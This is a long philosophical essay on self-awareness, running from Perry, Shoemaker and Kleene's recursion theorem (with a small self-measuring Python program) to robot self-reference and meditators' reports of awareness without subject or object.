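Mach had what some philosophers would call a direct belief about Mach, one that is about a person whatever description the believer has in mind, but it gave him no reason to straighten his coat. Perry's solution is to distinguish what a person believes from the state she is in when she believes it. If two shoppers both think "I am making a mess", they are in the same kind of state and will both check their carts, but their beliefs are about different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on this view there are no special first-person facts. The same fact makes both Perry's thought and "John Perry is making a mess" true.

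Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, drew the more radical conclusion that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Somebody who believes that his trousers are on fire ascribes to himself the property of having burning trousers, and somebody who believes that snow is white ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where snow is white. Lewis reached this conclusion by imagining two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world, but neither of whom knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, but it could not be a true proposition, because he already knew all of those. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, regards the handling of first-person beliefs as the main advantage of Lewis's theory over the traditional one. But Lewis's theory makes every belief first-personal, so arguably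 anything that has beliefs is self-aware. It also doesn't explain how a creature can ascribe a property to *itself*.

Some philosophers deny that "I" is special. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ordinary names can matter to action in the same way. A woman meeting Jones at the airport will wave to a man only if she believes he is Jones, yet nobody concludes that the name "Jones" has some deep connection with action. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), Ruth Millikan argues that a person who acts generally doesn't have to take into account the relation between an indexical (a word like "I", "here" or "now") and what it refers to. To pick up a cup, for instance, she has to take account of how far it is from her hand, and she can't learn that from the word "I". Perry still maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that there are some, at least in the sense he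 originally meant.

This dispute has less bearing than one might expect on what a machine would need. If Millikan is right, a mental name might serve the same function as "I", provided it is connected to the person's own limbs. But that connection can't be a further description of her, because she could again fail to realise that the description fits her.

### Shoemaker's argument

In 1968 Shoemaker argued that people cannot get all their knowledge of themselves by identifying something as themselves. Mach's mirror illustrates the reasoning:

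1. Mach sees that the man in front of him is shabby. This tells him that *he* is shabby only if he identifies the man as himself.
2. To do that, he must find something in the man that he knows to be true of himself alone. He could raise his arm, for example, and see the man do the same.
3. So he must already know something about himself, in this case that he is raising his arm.
4. If he knew this too by identifying somebody as himself, he would need still more knowledge of himself, and so on without end.
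5. So he knows some things about himself without identifying anyone.

This resembles Henrich's circle, but Shoemaker's conclusion is about knowledge and doesn't require a special kind of consciousness. He applied the argument to introspection as well. He argued that even if whatever I observe by introspection can only be me, I can use this fact to recognise it as myself only if I know that I am the one introspecting.

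*The Roots of Self-Awareness* compares this predicament to the old paradox of the learner, who apparently must already know a thing in order to learn it. The paper suggests that a person has a grasp of herself that comes before any particular self-knowledge and involves no identification. The argument shows that some judgements about oneself do not rest on identifying anything, but it doesn't quite establish that this earlier grasp exists, because a person might simply make those judgements without basing them on any prior acquaintance with herself.

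### Immunity to error

Suppose a man sees an ink stain on a collar in what he takes to be a mirror, and concludes that his own collar is stained. In fact he is looking through a window at somebody else. He is right that the collar he sees is stained, but wrong about whose it is. Shoemaker called this an error through misidentification. It occurs when someone knows that *a* is *F* and wrongly judges that *b* is *F* because she mistakes *a* for *b*. A judgement made on particular grounds is immune to this error if nobody judging on those grounds could go wrong in this way.

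Wittgenstein thought that a man who says his arm is broken may have mistaken somebody else's arm for his own, but that a man who says "I have toothache" can no more have mistaken somebody else for himself than he can "moan with pain by mistake" (quoted in *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media*). A moan comes from whoever is in pain and involves no opinion about who that is.

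Immunity to error through misidentification rules out only mistakes about who is in a state, so a person can still mistake a sensation of cold for pain. It also depends on the grounds for the judgement. A woman who judges from her own feelings that she is jealous cannot be mistaken about whose jealousy it is. But if she concludes that she is jealous because she overhears her analyst say that "Smith" is, she may have the wrong person, since he may have meant another Smith.

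Other philosophers, following James Pryor, use a stricter test. They ask whether the grounds for thinking that *I* am *F* could show only that *someone* is. Suppose surgeons could transplant memories. A man who seemed to remember a shipwreck might have good evidence that somebody had been shipwrecked, but be wrong to think it was him. He has not made the error Shoemaker defined, because he never identified another person and mistook that person for himself.

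Robert Howell, in *IEM and Subjectivity*, thinks that immunity to error through misidentification obscures more than it explains. His doubt seems reasonable when the question is the nature of the self, because a system that never identifies anything can't misidentify itself.

### Fixed by the wiring

Winfield's gauge meets Shoemaker's demand in this way because its wires run only to the robot's own battery. The robot's motors are connected only to its own wheels, so a low reading makes the right robot drive to the charger. The wiring fixes which robot the reading is about, so the program doesn't have to represent it.

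To make the robot talk about itself, an engineer needs only a little more:

1. The gauge gives a reading of 8 per cent.
2. The program inserts the number into a ready-made frame, *I have \_\_\_ per cent charge left*.
3. The robot's loudspeaker produces the sentence. Since "I" refers to whoever produces it, the sentence is about this robot.
4. Since the gauge reads only this robot's battery, the sentence is true of the robot it is about.

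No step compares the robot with anything. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I am*, describes the rule in step 3 as a function from the context in which somebody speaks to the speaker. When Elwood says "I am hungry now", "I" refers to Elwood and "now" to the moment of speaking, whatever he believes about who he is. There are apparent exceptions to the rule. If I leave a note on a sick colleague's door that reads "I am not here now", the "I" seems to refer to my colleague, and a driver who says "I'm empty" at a petrol station means her car. But these cases depend on what an audience will understand, and the robot's sentence does not.

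If an engineer connected the gauge to another robot's battery, the first robot would report that it was low on charge when the other robot was. This is not a misidentification by Shoemaker's definition, because the first robot never took the other robot for itself, but it is one by Pryor's stricter test, because the reading would still be evidence that *some* battery was low.

Pain appears to be different. If a surgeon connected the nerves of one woman's arm to another woman's brain, pinching the first woman's arm would cause the second woman to feel a pain, and that pain would be the second woman's own. So it seems no rewiring could make her wrong about whose pain it was. But this assumes that rewiring can't separate the pain from her awareness of it. Armstrong thinks a brain's scanning is separate from the state it scans, so on his view a surgeon might be able to connect one brain's scanner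 to another brain's pain. If that is possible, people, like the robot, are immune to this error only because of how their brains happen to be connected. Phenomenologists would deny that it is possible, because they don't think a pain and the awareness of it are two separable things.

Wiring is enough while all the information arrives through channels that can only concern one robot, but not when the robot receives information about itself from outside. The computer scientist Donald Perlis, in *Consciousness as Self-Function*, imagines a robot called Ralph, whose store of knowledge contains the sentences "Sue is Canadian" and "Ralph is American". The second sentence is about Ralph, but it has no more connection with him than the first unless something links the name to his own body. Replacing "Ralph" with "I" or adding "I am Ralph" does not by itself supply that link. With a suitable link,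 Ralph could order a replacement for his broken arm. But Perlis points out that Ralph could order an arm for Sue in the same way, by looking up the factory that built her, so the procedure does not depend on the arm being his own.

Rosenthal's account of what makes a thought first-personal goes beyond wiring. When a woman thinks "I am in pain", he holds, the mental equivalent of "I" refers to whoever is thinking the thought, but the thought doesn't describe her as its thinker. She is disposed, if the question comes up, to have a further thought that the person the first thought was about is the person who was thinking it, though usually the question doesn't come up. An engineer could give a robot a similar disposition, so that when someone asked who "I" stood for in one of its sentences, it would name the machine that produced the sentence.

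Perry's argument causes trouble here, because if the woman's further thought is only that the person in pain is the thinker of a certain thought, she could believe this without realising that she was the thinker. One might answer that she can't doubt that she is the subject of *these* conscious states, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that P. F. Strawson and Gareth Evans think a person can single out "these" states only by thinking of them as her own. Rosenthal can avoid the problem by saying that he is describing what people are disposed to do when they use "I", not replacing the word with a description. There may be nothing more to grasping "I" than having such dispositions.

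### A program that reports its own length

Self-reference can look like an obstacle for machines. A program that contained a complete description of itself would apparently have to contain a description of that description, and so on. In 1938 the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that removes this worry. It is now called the recursion theorem. Write *φₑ*(*y*) for the output of program *e* on input *y*:

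For every computable function *g*, there is a program *e* such that *φₑ*(*y*) = *g*(*e*, *y*) for every *y*.

So anything that a machine could compute from a program's text and an input, some program computes from *its own* text and that input. The proof is short:

1. For any program *x*, let *D*(*x*) be the program that takes an input *y* and runs *x* on the pair (*x*, *y*). A machine can write out the text of *D*(*x*) if it has the text of *x*.
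2. Let *p* be a program that takes a pair (*x*, *y*) and computes *g*(*D*(*x*), *y*).
3. Let *e* be *D*(*p*).
4. Given *y*, the program *e* runs *p* on the pair (*p*, *y*). The result is *g*(*D*(*p*), *y*), which is *g*(*e*, *y*).

To get a program that reports its own length, let *g*(*e*, *y*) be the number of characters in *e*, whatever *y* is. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough:

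```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

The first line stores a template under the name *s*, in which `%r` marks a gap, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single per cent sign. In the second line, `s % s` fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, which produces the exact text of the whole program. `len` counts the characters in that text, including the line break, and the program prints 50. The program doesn't read the file it is stored in, and nobody has written the number 50 into it. There is no regress, because the program uses the template twice, once as instructions for building a text and once as material to put into that text.

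But if a programmer adds a space at the end of the second line, the program has 51 characters and still prints 50. It measures a text that it has built, which is normally identical to its own, but it doesn't check that the two match. Similarly, Mach didn't know that the man he saw was himself until he noticed the mirror.

Two computers can also run this program side by side. Both will print 50, and the text describes both equally well. By Kleene's theorem, a program can use its entire text in whatever it computes, but the text would not show which of the two computers was running it. Similarly, each of Lewis's gods has a complete description of the world but cannot tell from it which god he is. A battery gauge, by contrast, contains hardly any description of the robot, but its reading comes from this robot and no other. A machine could have both a detailed self-description and wiring that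 connects the description to the machine it describes.

### Rosen's closed loops

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, in *Drawing the Boundary Between Subject and Object*, argued in 1993 that minds involve a kind of loop that no machine can contain. In a machine, he held, causes lead from earlier states to later ones and from parts to wholes, never the other way. He found a parallel in mathematics, where some definitions are "impredicative", which means that they define a thing by reference to a collection that already includes it. The least upper bound of a set of numbers is an example, because it is the smallest member of the collection of upper bounds to which it belongs. Mathematicians who tried to build everything step by step from simple elements, without such circles, lost most of mathematics. Rosen's argument runs roughly as follows:

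1. A mind can reason in ways that contain closed loops and that no formal system captures.
2. If the mind is part of the objective world, causal relations in the world must match its reasoning, so they must contain closed loops too.
3. Machines contain no closed loops of causes.
4. So the mind is not a machine.

He thought that scientists had wrongly equated the objective with the mechanical, and that they should accept "complex" systems, which contain closed loops, as part of the objective world. He didn't conclude that the mind is outside nature, and his view allowed that a physical system could be aware of itself, though a robot could not.

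Rosen takes his account of impredicative definitions from Kleene, whose recursion theorem counts against a simple version of the argument. If the loops are only cases of self-reference, machines can have them, and engineers can build them step by step without a circular definition. Rosen would answer that a program's symbols refer to nothing, because he thought that formalising a system removes everything its symbols stand for, including the system itself. But a program in a working robot does more than manipulate symbols by formal rules, because the robot's reading of 8 per cent is connected to a battery and controls what the robot does.

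Rosen's appeal to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem is weaker. He says that statements such as "this proposition is unprovable in a given formalization" fall outside the formalisation, but a formal system of arithmetic can express the statement it cannot prove. The theorem shows that every consistent system of this kind whose axioms a machine can list leaves some such statement undecided. It doesn't show that a human mind can decide all of them, so step 1 has little support.

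Step 3 has a different problem, which is that Rosen gives no example of a loop in the brain that is closed in the sense he requires. A thermostat and a heater affect each other in a loop, but he would presumably not count it as closed, because each effect comes a moment after its cause. Feedback loops in the brain take time as well. Rosen considers the objection that somebody could copy an observer particle by particle, and replies that assembling the copy would itself be complex, but it is hard to see why that would stop the copy from working.

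### Strong self-reference

Perlis calls the self-reference in Gödel's and Turing's theorems "delegated", because somebody outside the system has to interpret the symbols. The sentence "This sentence has five words", for example, refers to itself only for people who can read it. He doesn't think delegated self-reference is enough for a mind, but he thinks a machine could have a stronger kind, which he proposes *is* consciousness.

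His example is Ralph's arm again. Suppose Ralph needs the new arm within 24 hours. He must plan how to get it, but the planning takes time, so he must keep track of how long he has been planning. Keeping track takes time too. If a separate module watched each level, there would have to be a module to watch the last one. Perlis concludes that Ralph must treat all of this activity as himself, including the activity of treating it so. He offers three conditions for strong self-reference by a system *G* in an action *A*:

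1. *G* models the performance of *A*.
2. That modelling is part of the same performance of *A*.
3. The model includes the fact that the modelling is part of what it models.

Perlis admits that these conditions are not entirely clear and describes them as rough guides for further study. He thinks that people satisfy them when they say "I am now speaking English", and that something faster and wordless satisfies them whenever people are conscious. To show what this wordless form might be like, he asks the reader to imagine seeing an apple and then to remove the redness, brightness, shape, and finally the knowledge that an apple is there. He suggests that a bare sense of "here I am" remains, and that it is present in all experience. He contrasts his theory with Rosenthal's, in which one level of representation is directed at another, whereas in strong self-reference a single level refers to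 itself.

Ralph's deadline does not seem to require any of this. An engineer could connect an alarm to Ralph's processor and set it to interrupt him after an hour, whatever he was doing. The alarm would stop the planning, the watching of the planning, and any further levels of watching, without modelling them. Perlis could reply that an alarm can't decide how best to divide the hour. But a rough estimate would be enough for that, and Ralph could include in it the few seconds he needs to make it.

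The three conditions may also be too easy to meet. By the recursion theorem, a program can use its own text, including the part that does the modelling, to model what it is doing. If the program uses the result to decide when to stop, nobody outside has to interpret that result, so the self-reference is no longer merely delegated. Perlis must either accept that such a program would be conscious or add a condition that excludes it. He calls defining strong self-reference a technical problem, not a philosophical one, but his conditions don't yet give an engineer anything definite to build. His reason for expecting such a process to feel like something is also tentative, since he claims only that it is not obviously wrong.

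### True of a system or manifest to it

Anscombe argued that self-awareness cannot be explained by the rule that "I" refers to whoever produces it. She imagined people who each have two names. One, from "B" to "Z", is on the person's chest, and everybody else uses it. The other, "A", is on the inside of everyone's wrist, and each person uses it to report his own actions. So "A" follows the same rule as "I". But Anscombe thought that these people might still lack self-consciousness. Each might observe a body, which happens to be his, and report what it did as he would report anyone else's actions. A language model that writes "I" obeys the rule too. One could add that each person uses "A" to refer to himself *as himself*, but then the rule relies on the notion it was supposed to explain.

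Lucy O'Brien and others answer that the rule was meant only to specify what "I" refers to, not to explain what it takes to think of oneself as oneself. Evans tried to explain this by comparing "I" with "here". Someone who thinks "it's cold here" has a way of receiving information about the place where she is and is ready to act on it there, without first finding her position on a map. In Evans's view, "I" is similarly tied to ways of receiving information about oneself and to a readiness to act on it. Anscombe's "A" seems to lack these ties, because its users rely on observing themselves from outside. If they could also report an ache or the position of an unseen leg as "A's", and acted at once on what they learned about "A", it would be hard to say how "A" differed from "I".

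An engineer can build a network of this kind. Suppose a robot's camera faces a mirror and shows a robot with a dented wheel. The program compares the movements in the image with the commands it sends to its own motors. When they match, it records the dent in the same place as the readings from its gauges, and the robot drives off to have the wheel repaired. Quassim Cassam thinks that genuine self-consciousness requires a creature to be able to think of its different experiences as belonging to the same self. Separate gauges would not provide this, but a single record of all their readings would at least be a step towards it.

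Zahavi would say that the identity is still only true of the robot. The image, the record and the repair all concern the robot, but none of them ever appears to it as its own. An engineer may ask what Mach had that the robot lacks. Zahavi's answer is that Mach already experienced his tiredness as his own before he looked up, and that when he recognised himself he connected the face in the mirror with a self he was already familiar with. The engineer can reply that tiredness is another signal that could have come only from Mach's own body. Perry's test for a first-person thought, whether someone changes what he is doing, can't decide between them, because the robot passes it by going to have its wheel repaired and Mach would pass it by straightening his coat.

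## Reports of awareness without subject and object

In 1986 Robert Forman, a scholar of religion, published a first-person account of a morning's meditation that ended with a knock on the door. The meditator heard the knock clearly and realised that for some time before it there had been nothing in particular to be aware of, yet hearing it did not feel like waking up. Metzinger (2020), in *Minimal phenomenal experience*, quotes this account and fifteen others while looking for the simplest kind of conscious experience.

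If such accounts are accurate, awareness does not always involve a relation between a subject and an object, and those who hold that basic self-awareness is non-objectifying can cite these experiences as an example. But many of these accounts also deny that anyone was present in the experience. That is hard to reconcile with Zahavi's claim that a person's experience is always given to her as her own, or with Nida-Rümelin's claim that she is always aware of herself as the one to whom things appear. It is easier to reconcile with the views of Dignāga and Sartre, who thought that experience is aware of itself without belonging to a self.

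### What people report

Nondual awareness is awareness without a division into subject and object, and it can include perceptions. Someone doing walking meditation may see the path and feel her feet without feeling separate from what she sees. One advanced meditator described it as "like the world looking, not ME looking". Other people report what Metzinger calls full absorption, in which awareness itself is the only thing they can describe afterwards.

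Josipovic and Miskovic (*Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience*, 2020) complain that researchers often confuse nondual awareness with minimal phenomenal experience. A meditator whose mind is almost empty may still experience herself as someone watching the emptiness, so an experience with very little in it can still have a subject and an object.

People describe full absorption mostly by what was absent. They say there were no thoughts or sensations, no time passed, and they had no body and were nowhere. They often add that the experience was boundless. Metzinger thinks this means only that there was nothing beyond a boundary to which they could have turned their attention, and he warns against taking it to mean that they experienced an infinite space.

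Such reports come from people recovering from unconsciousness as well as from meditators. William James recorded that a person coming round from a faint may feel that something exists "without the least trace of a distinction between the me and the not-me". Someone regaining consciousness after a severe accident described an awareness with "no I as its subject and no content as its object". These accounts are valuable because neither person was using a technique meant to produce the state. But people regaining consciousness are poor witnesses to what is happening to them.

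Josipovic and Miskovic report that around 30 per cent of dreams recorded in carefully kept diaries had no content the dreamer could describe. Researchers call these white dreams. When one team woke sleepers repeatedly early in the night, it found white dreams in close to 40 per cent of awakenings from two stages of non-REM sleep, in which vivid dreams are less common. The sleepers may simply have forgotten what they dreamed. Brain recordings suggest that the dreams might instead have had faint content, because fast electrical activity in sensory areas was stronger in white dreams than in dreamless sleep but weaker than in dreams that people could recall. White dreams are therefore weak evidence that anyone is ever aware without being aware of something.

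Practitioners of Tibetan sleep yoga describe a dreamless sleep in which awareness recognises itself without any images. They have trained for years to reach this state and know how their tradition describes it. Sleepers without such training also report a "void", but many also mention darkness or a feeling of floating, so their experience may not be completely empty.

### A survey of meditators

Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, surveyed meditators online in five languages in early 2020. They received 3,627 responses and could use 1,403. The participants had a median age of 52, and 77 per cent meditated regularly. Of the 2,466 people who answered an opening question about whether they had ever experienced "pure awareness", 2,257 said yes.

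Each participant chose one such experience and answered 92 questions about it on a slider from 0 to 100. Some questions were simple, such as "Did you experience time?" and "Was there a sense of self?" One of the more complicated ones asked whether it had seemed that a "pure knowing" was aware only of itself, while the participant had nothing to do with it.

Gamma and Metzinger then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and settled on 12 groups, or factors. Four concern familiar parts of meditation: effort and the sense of time, thoughts and feelings, sensory perception, and control over one's own mind. Six more cover peace and bliss, wakeful presence, luminosity, a quality like self-touch, awareness during sleep, and a knowing that knows itself.

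The remaining two bear most directly on the subject-object relation. "Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness" combines questions about a void, losing the boundary between oneself and one's surroundings, and the pure knowing that knows only itself. People who scored high on these questions tended to report a weaker sense of self. Gamma and Metzinger conclude that there is now empirical evidence for self-awareness without an ego.

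The last factor, "Witness Consciousness", is named after the Advaita witness and is based on just two questions, about the presence of a passive observer and of an impersonal one. It had almost no correlation with the emptiness factor (0.07) and a slightly larger one with effort and the sense of time (0.25). So meditators who noticed an observer were hardly more likely than others to report awareness without a self. This is surprising if both are glimpses of the Advaita witness. An Advaitin could answer that an observer whose presence somebody notices is an object, and therefore isn't the witness.

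The survey shows which answers go together, but it can't show that the experiences were as people described them. The 12 factors account for only 44 per cent of the variation in the answers, and the statistical tests for choosing the number of factors gave results ranging from 4 to 14. Gamma and Metzinger also included two almost identical questions about radiance, and only about half of the participants gave both questions scores within ten points of each other.

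A more serious problem is that the participants may have learned how to describe their experience before they had it. Metzinger drew the questions from contemplative literature and from conversations with advanced practitioners, mostly from the Vipassana and Zen traditions, whose techniques were also the two most common among the participants. A meditator whose teachers have told her for ten years that awareness knows itself will probably agree with that statement on a questionnaire. Gamma and Metzinger acknowledge this danger and call it "theory contamination". Their survey is good evidence that meditators describe certain experiences in similar ways, but much weaker evidence that those experiences had no subject.

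### Recording the brain

In 2012 Zoran Josipovic, a neuroscientist at New York University, and his colleagues scanned about two dozen experienced meditators. They compared two large brain systems, one more active when people think about themselves and the other when they deal with their surroundings. Activity in one usually falls as activity in the other rises. Compared with simply looking at a fixed point, this opposition was weaker during nondual meditation and stronger during meditation focused on a single object. The scans do not show whether any of the participants had stopped experiencing themselves as a subject.

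In 2020, Ulf Winter and colleagues published a study of a single meditator with more than 50,000 hours of practice. He reported an episode of awareness without content while they were recording his brain activity. During the episode, his alpha waves weakened sharply and his slower theta waves grew stronger. Connectivity increased within a network that directs attention to the outside world and decreased in the rear part of the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves. The team interpreted this as a state of attention that shuts out sensations and thoughts.

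In 2024 Melanie Boly and colleagues released a study that used caps with 256 electrodes to record the brain activity of long-term Vajrayana and Zen meditators. When the meditators reached what they called pure presence, their brains produced less electrical activity than when their minds wandered. The drop was most consistent in fast gamma waves, and largest on the inner surface of the brain, towards the back. The slow waves typical of dreamless sleep were also weak, so the meditators had not fallen asleep.

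Few people can enter these states on request, so researchers study small numbers of expert meditators, whose brains may have differed from other people's before they took up meditation. The researchers also depend on the meditators to say when the state occurred. A person in full absorption has few thoughts, is very relaxed and makes no effort. Any of these could cause the differences in the recordings, even if the sense of being a subject never went away.

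### A distinct awareness or a model of alertness

Josipovic (2021), in *Implicit–explicit gradient of nondual awareness or consciousness as such*, holds that nondual awareness is present in the background of every conscious experience and can become explicit. He compares it to a mirror, with a person's perceptions and thoughts as the reflections and her level of alertness as the light in the room. The mirror needs some light to reflect anything, but changing the light changes only the reflections.

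Josipovic thinks that this awareness knows itself without representing itself, so his *Reflexivity gradient* (2024) distinguishes it from attention, metacognition and monitoring. Attention selects some contents over others. Metacognition, such as judging how confident one is, makes one of a person's own mental states an object of thought. Monitoring picks out whatever is important at the moment and, in his view, makes the brain switch between its self-related and outward-looking systems. Nondual awareness selects and judges nothing, and brings the two systems closer together. He also argues against Rosenthal that being aware of one's awareness cannot require a third mental state, because meditators report that it is immediate. Rosenthal can answer this as he can answer Kriegel, by saying that the awareness only has to seem immediate.

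Josipovic's candidate in the brain is a network around the central precuneus, an area on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, towards the back of the head. The network also includes parts of the prefrontal, cingulate and lower parietal cortex. He chose it because the central precuneus can connect with both of the systems that nondual awareness is supposed to unite. Josipovic expects the following when nondual awareness becomes explicit in somebody who is awake:

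- The network enters a state of sustained resonance, especially between the central precuneus and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.
- The central precuneus becomes less closely connected with the right angular gyrus, because the person's sense of where her body ends relaxes.
- When awareness then recognises itself, areas involved in concepts and word meanings become less active.

Metzinger starts with alertness. He distinguishes arousal, which is a physical condition of the brain, from tonic alertness, which is the ability to stay attentive without any prompt from outside. Wakefulness, as he uses the word, is the *experience* of being alert. His hypothesis is that this experience is the content of a predictive model, and it explains the meditators' reports roughly as follows:

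1. A person's brain keeps itself ready to take in information, even when nothing is happening.
2. It also forms an estimate of how ready it is.
3. Normally she doesn't notice this estimate, because her brain is also representing the world and a self that perceives it.
4. In full absorption these other representations disappear and the estimate remains. It represents neither a person nor a thing, so she later describes it as awareness without subject or object.

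An experience that seems to have no content therefore does have content. He associates tonic alertness with the cingulo-opercular network, which includes parts of the frontal and cingulate cortex. He suggests that severely brain-damaged patients who still have cycles of sleeping and waking but show no sign of consciousness may be alert without having a model of their alertness. Because a model can be wrong, he also suggests that awareness in dreamless sleep might be a hallucination of being awake.

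The two views are closer than they look. Josipovic uses "representation" only for concepts and symbols, and he leaves open whether nondual awareness involves no representation or just less of it. Metzinger's model contains neither concepts nor symbols. They can therefore both accept that the meditator is aware of being aware without having the thought "I am aware". But Metzinger thinks this awareness is an estimate, which could be mistaken, whereas Josipovic thinks it simply knows itself.

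Their predictions differ more clearly:

| | Josipovic | Metzinger |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity to look for | Resonance in the central precuneus network | A model of alertness, which probably involves the cingulo-opercular network |
| If a meditator becomes tired | Awareness itself stays the same, above some minimum of arousal | The experience of wakefulness weakens, unless the estimate is wrong |
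| Awareness in dreamless sleep | Genuine awareness at a low level of arousal | Possibly a false estimate of alertness |

No existing result decides between them. Boly's team found the largest drop in activity in a region that includes the precuneus, where Josipovic expects a sustained resonance. But he also says that the network settles into a low-power state once nondual awareness is established, and that its activity may shift towards the back when there is no other content, so his theory could fit many different recordings. The two networks also overlap in the cingulate cortex, so activity there would support both. Josipovic concedes that nondual awareness may have the same neural basis as attention or arousal, or as the brain's models of them.

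An experimenter could vary how tired expert meditators are and ask them how their awareness changes. Josipovic could explain a report of dimmer awareness by saying that the awareness was merely less explicit, while Metzinger could explain a report of no dimming by saying that the meditators' brains had overestimated their alertness. The test would be fair only if Josipovic first said how to measure explicitness, and Metzinger how to measure the brain's estimate of its alertness, without relying on the meditators' answers.

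In 2025 Ruben Laukkonen, Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria proposed that a brain's model of the world is conscious when its estimates feed back through the whole system, so that the model includes the information that it exists. The model is predictive, as in Metzinger's view, but also aware of itself without a self at its centre, as in Josipovic's. If such a mechanism is possible, it becomes even harder to tell an awareness that knows itself from one that models itself.

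Josipovic suggests that the network informs itself, and the rest of the brain, that it is available to process information, and that the person experiences this as awareness knowing itself. He admits that a simple electronic circuit could inform itself in the same way without being conscious, and adds that nondual awareness needs a human-level brain. A further weakness of his mechanism is that he doesn't explain what the brain contributes that the circuit lacks.

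Metzinger and Josipovic both look for nondual awareness in the brain. Metzinger assumes that consciousness is part of nature and says he has not argued for this. Josipovic compares consciousness and the brain to two sides of a coin, neither of which can be reduced to the other. Neither treats the absence of a subject and an object as a sign that awareness could exist without a brain.

### Experiences that do not seem one's own

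In 1970 the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor described a case of thought insertion, which some people with schizophrenia report. A woman said that she would look out of the window and think the garden looked nice, but then the thoughts of the television presenter Eamonn Andrews would come into her mind. She said that he treated her mind like a screen and flashed his thoughts onto it. If every experience seems to a person to be her own, it is hard to see how this woman could have believed that some of the thoughts in her mind were his.

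The usual reply is that she denied only having produced the thoughts. This fits the distinction the philosophers G. Lynn Stephens and George Graham make between being the one in whose mind a thought occurs and being the one who thinks it. The patient never doubted that the thoughts were in *her* mind, which is why she objected to them.

This reply explains her complaint well, but it is incomplete. Most people have had a song stuck in their heads that they didn't choose and couldn't stop, and they don't attribute it to a television presenter. Defenders can answer that the patient also formed a delusion to explain her strange experience. Alexandre Billon has suggested instead that patients come across inserted thoughts much as they might come across a remark on a page, and that there is nothing it is like for them to think these thoughts. If so, inserted thoughts are not conscious experiences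 in the relevant sense, and they are no exception to the claim about mineness.

People with depersonalisation say that they feel like robots or seem to be watching their lives from outside. Some say their thoughts and feelings don't seem to be theirs. Unlike patients with thought insertion, they usually know that this is only how it seems. Depersonalisation is a problem for both sides. If ordinary experience has no quality that makes it feel like one's own, as Armstrong's view suggests, these people shouldn't notice anything missing. But if they have lost such a quality and still have experiences, not every experience has it.

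Zahavi can reply that people with depersonalisation have lost a sense of familiarity or closeness, but not the first-personal way their feelings appear. A woman who says that her fear doesn't feel like hers is usually distressed about it, and she doesn't wonder who is distressed. The reply is plausible for most cases, but less convincing for the cases of complete depersonalisation that Metzinger cites.

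High doses of psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin or LSD can cause ego dissolution. Josipovic explains it as a temporary relaxation of the model that divides experience into subject and object, and expects less activity in the default mode network. But he doesn't count it as full nondual awareness unless awareness also recognises itself. Ego dissolution covers several different experiences. One person forgets her name and her past, another can't tell where her body ends, and a third feels at one with the universe. The third still seems to have an enlarged self. Only somebody who reported an experience with no sense of self at all would be a clear exception to universal mineness, and such people are the least able to describe what happened.

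Defenders always reply that the experience was still given to someone. If this means only that it occurred in someone who could later talk about it, no report could count against the claim, because every report comes from someone. Zahavi means more than that. He thinks living through a pain feels different from knowing about one, even when a person has no thought of herself. But then reports that this difference disappeared are evidence against him, and he needs a reason other than his theory to reject them.

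### Remembering a state without a subject

A meditator who says "I had an experience in which there was no self" seems to contradict herself. If there was no self, who had the experience? Gamma and Metzinger regard this as a serious problem for research like theirs. They point out that autobiographical memory, in a strong sense of the term, is memory of events that a person experienced as happening to herself, so a state experienced without a self cannot be remembered in this way.

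A meditator who reports that she had an experience without a self contradicts herself only if she claims that nobody was there at all. Someone absorbed in a film may not think about herself for an hour, and she can truthfully say afterwards, "I forgot myself." The "I" refers to the woman who sat in the cinema, whether or not she appeared in her own experience. Metzinger similarly thinks that in full absorption the subject who knows something is the whole organism, even though no self is part of the experience.

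A defender of mineness can use Dignāga's argument from memory. The meditator remembers the episode as something she went through, so she must have experienced it as hers at the time. Gamma and Metzinger suggest that the brain may instead store the episode without a self and add one when she recalls it. They admit that nobody has yet gathered the evidence to show this. If they are right, the "I" in her memory is not evidence about the original experience.

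It is harder to establish that she is remembering the absence of a self. She may have forgotten a self that was there, as people forget most of what they felt while driving to work. Or she may have been unconscious for a few minutes and formed the impression of a peaceful, empty awareness as she came to. The meditator in Forman's account concluded only after hearing the knock that there had been awareness before it.

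Asking people during the experience would avoid the problem of memory, but it would probably end the state. To answer, a meditator has to understand the question, decide what to say and press a button, and she would then experience herself as doing these things. Involuntary signals might help, as eye movements did in the experiment with alternating images. But researchers can learn which signals accompany the state only by asking people afterwards.

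## Does being no object to oneself mean being non-physical?

Śaṅkara and Kant both denied that the knower is an object to itself, but only Śaṅkara placed it outside the physical world. Anyone who infers from the first claim that the knower is not physical seems to need an argument like this:

1. A subject cannot be an object to itself.
2. Anything physical can be an object.
3. So no subject is physical.

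### An object to whom, and when?

Step 1 concerns a subject's awareness of itself, but step 2 does not specify who is aware of the physical thing, or when. Suppose a woman is deciding what to cook. Even if she cannot make an object of herself while deciding, a neuroscientist could scan her brain then, and she could look back on her decision an hour later. She might therefore be a physical thing that other people can observe while she is deciding but that she can observe only afterwards.

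The argument is valid only if "an object" means the same in both steps, and each way of arranging this makes one of the steps hard to accept:

- *An object to itself, now.* Step 2 is then false, because a stone is physical and is never an object to itself.
- *An object to somebody, at some time.* Step 1 then says that nobody could ever observe a subject. If subjects are brains, surgeons observe them regularly, so nobody can accept step 1 without having already decided that subjects aren't brains.
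- *An object to this woman, now.* Step 2 then says that she can now make an object of every physical thing, including whatever is doing her thinking. A materialist who accepts step 1 will say that whatever does her thinking is the exception.

Another problem is that people can be aware of a thing without recognising it. Suppose the woman watches a live scan of her own brain. If materialism is true, she is looking at the thing that is doing the looking, though nothing on the screen looks like a subject to her. Mach saw himself on the omnibus but took himself for a shabby stranger. So a subject may sometimes be an object to itself even if it never appears to itself *as* the subject, and how it appears to itself doesn't settle whether it is physical.

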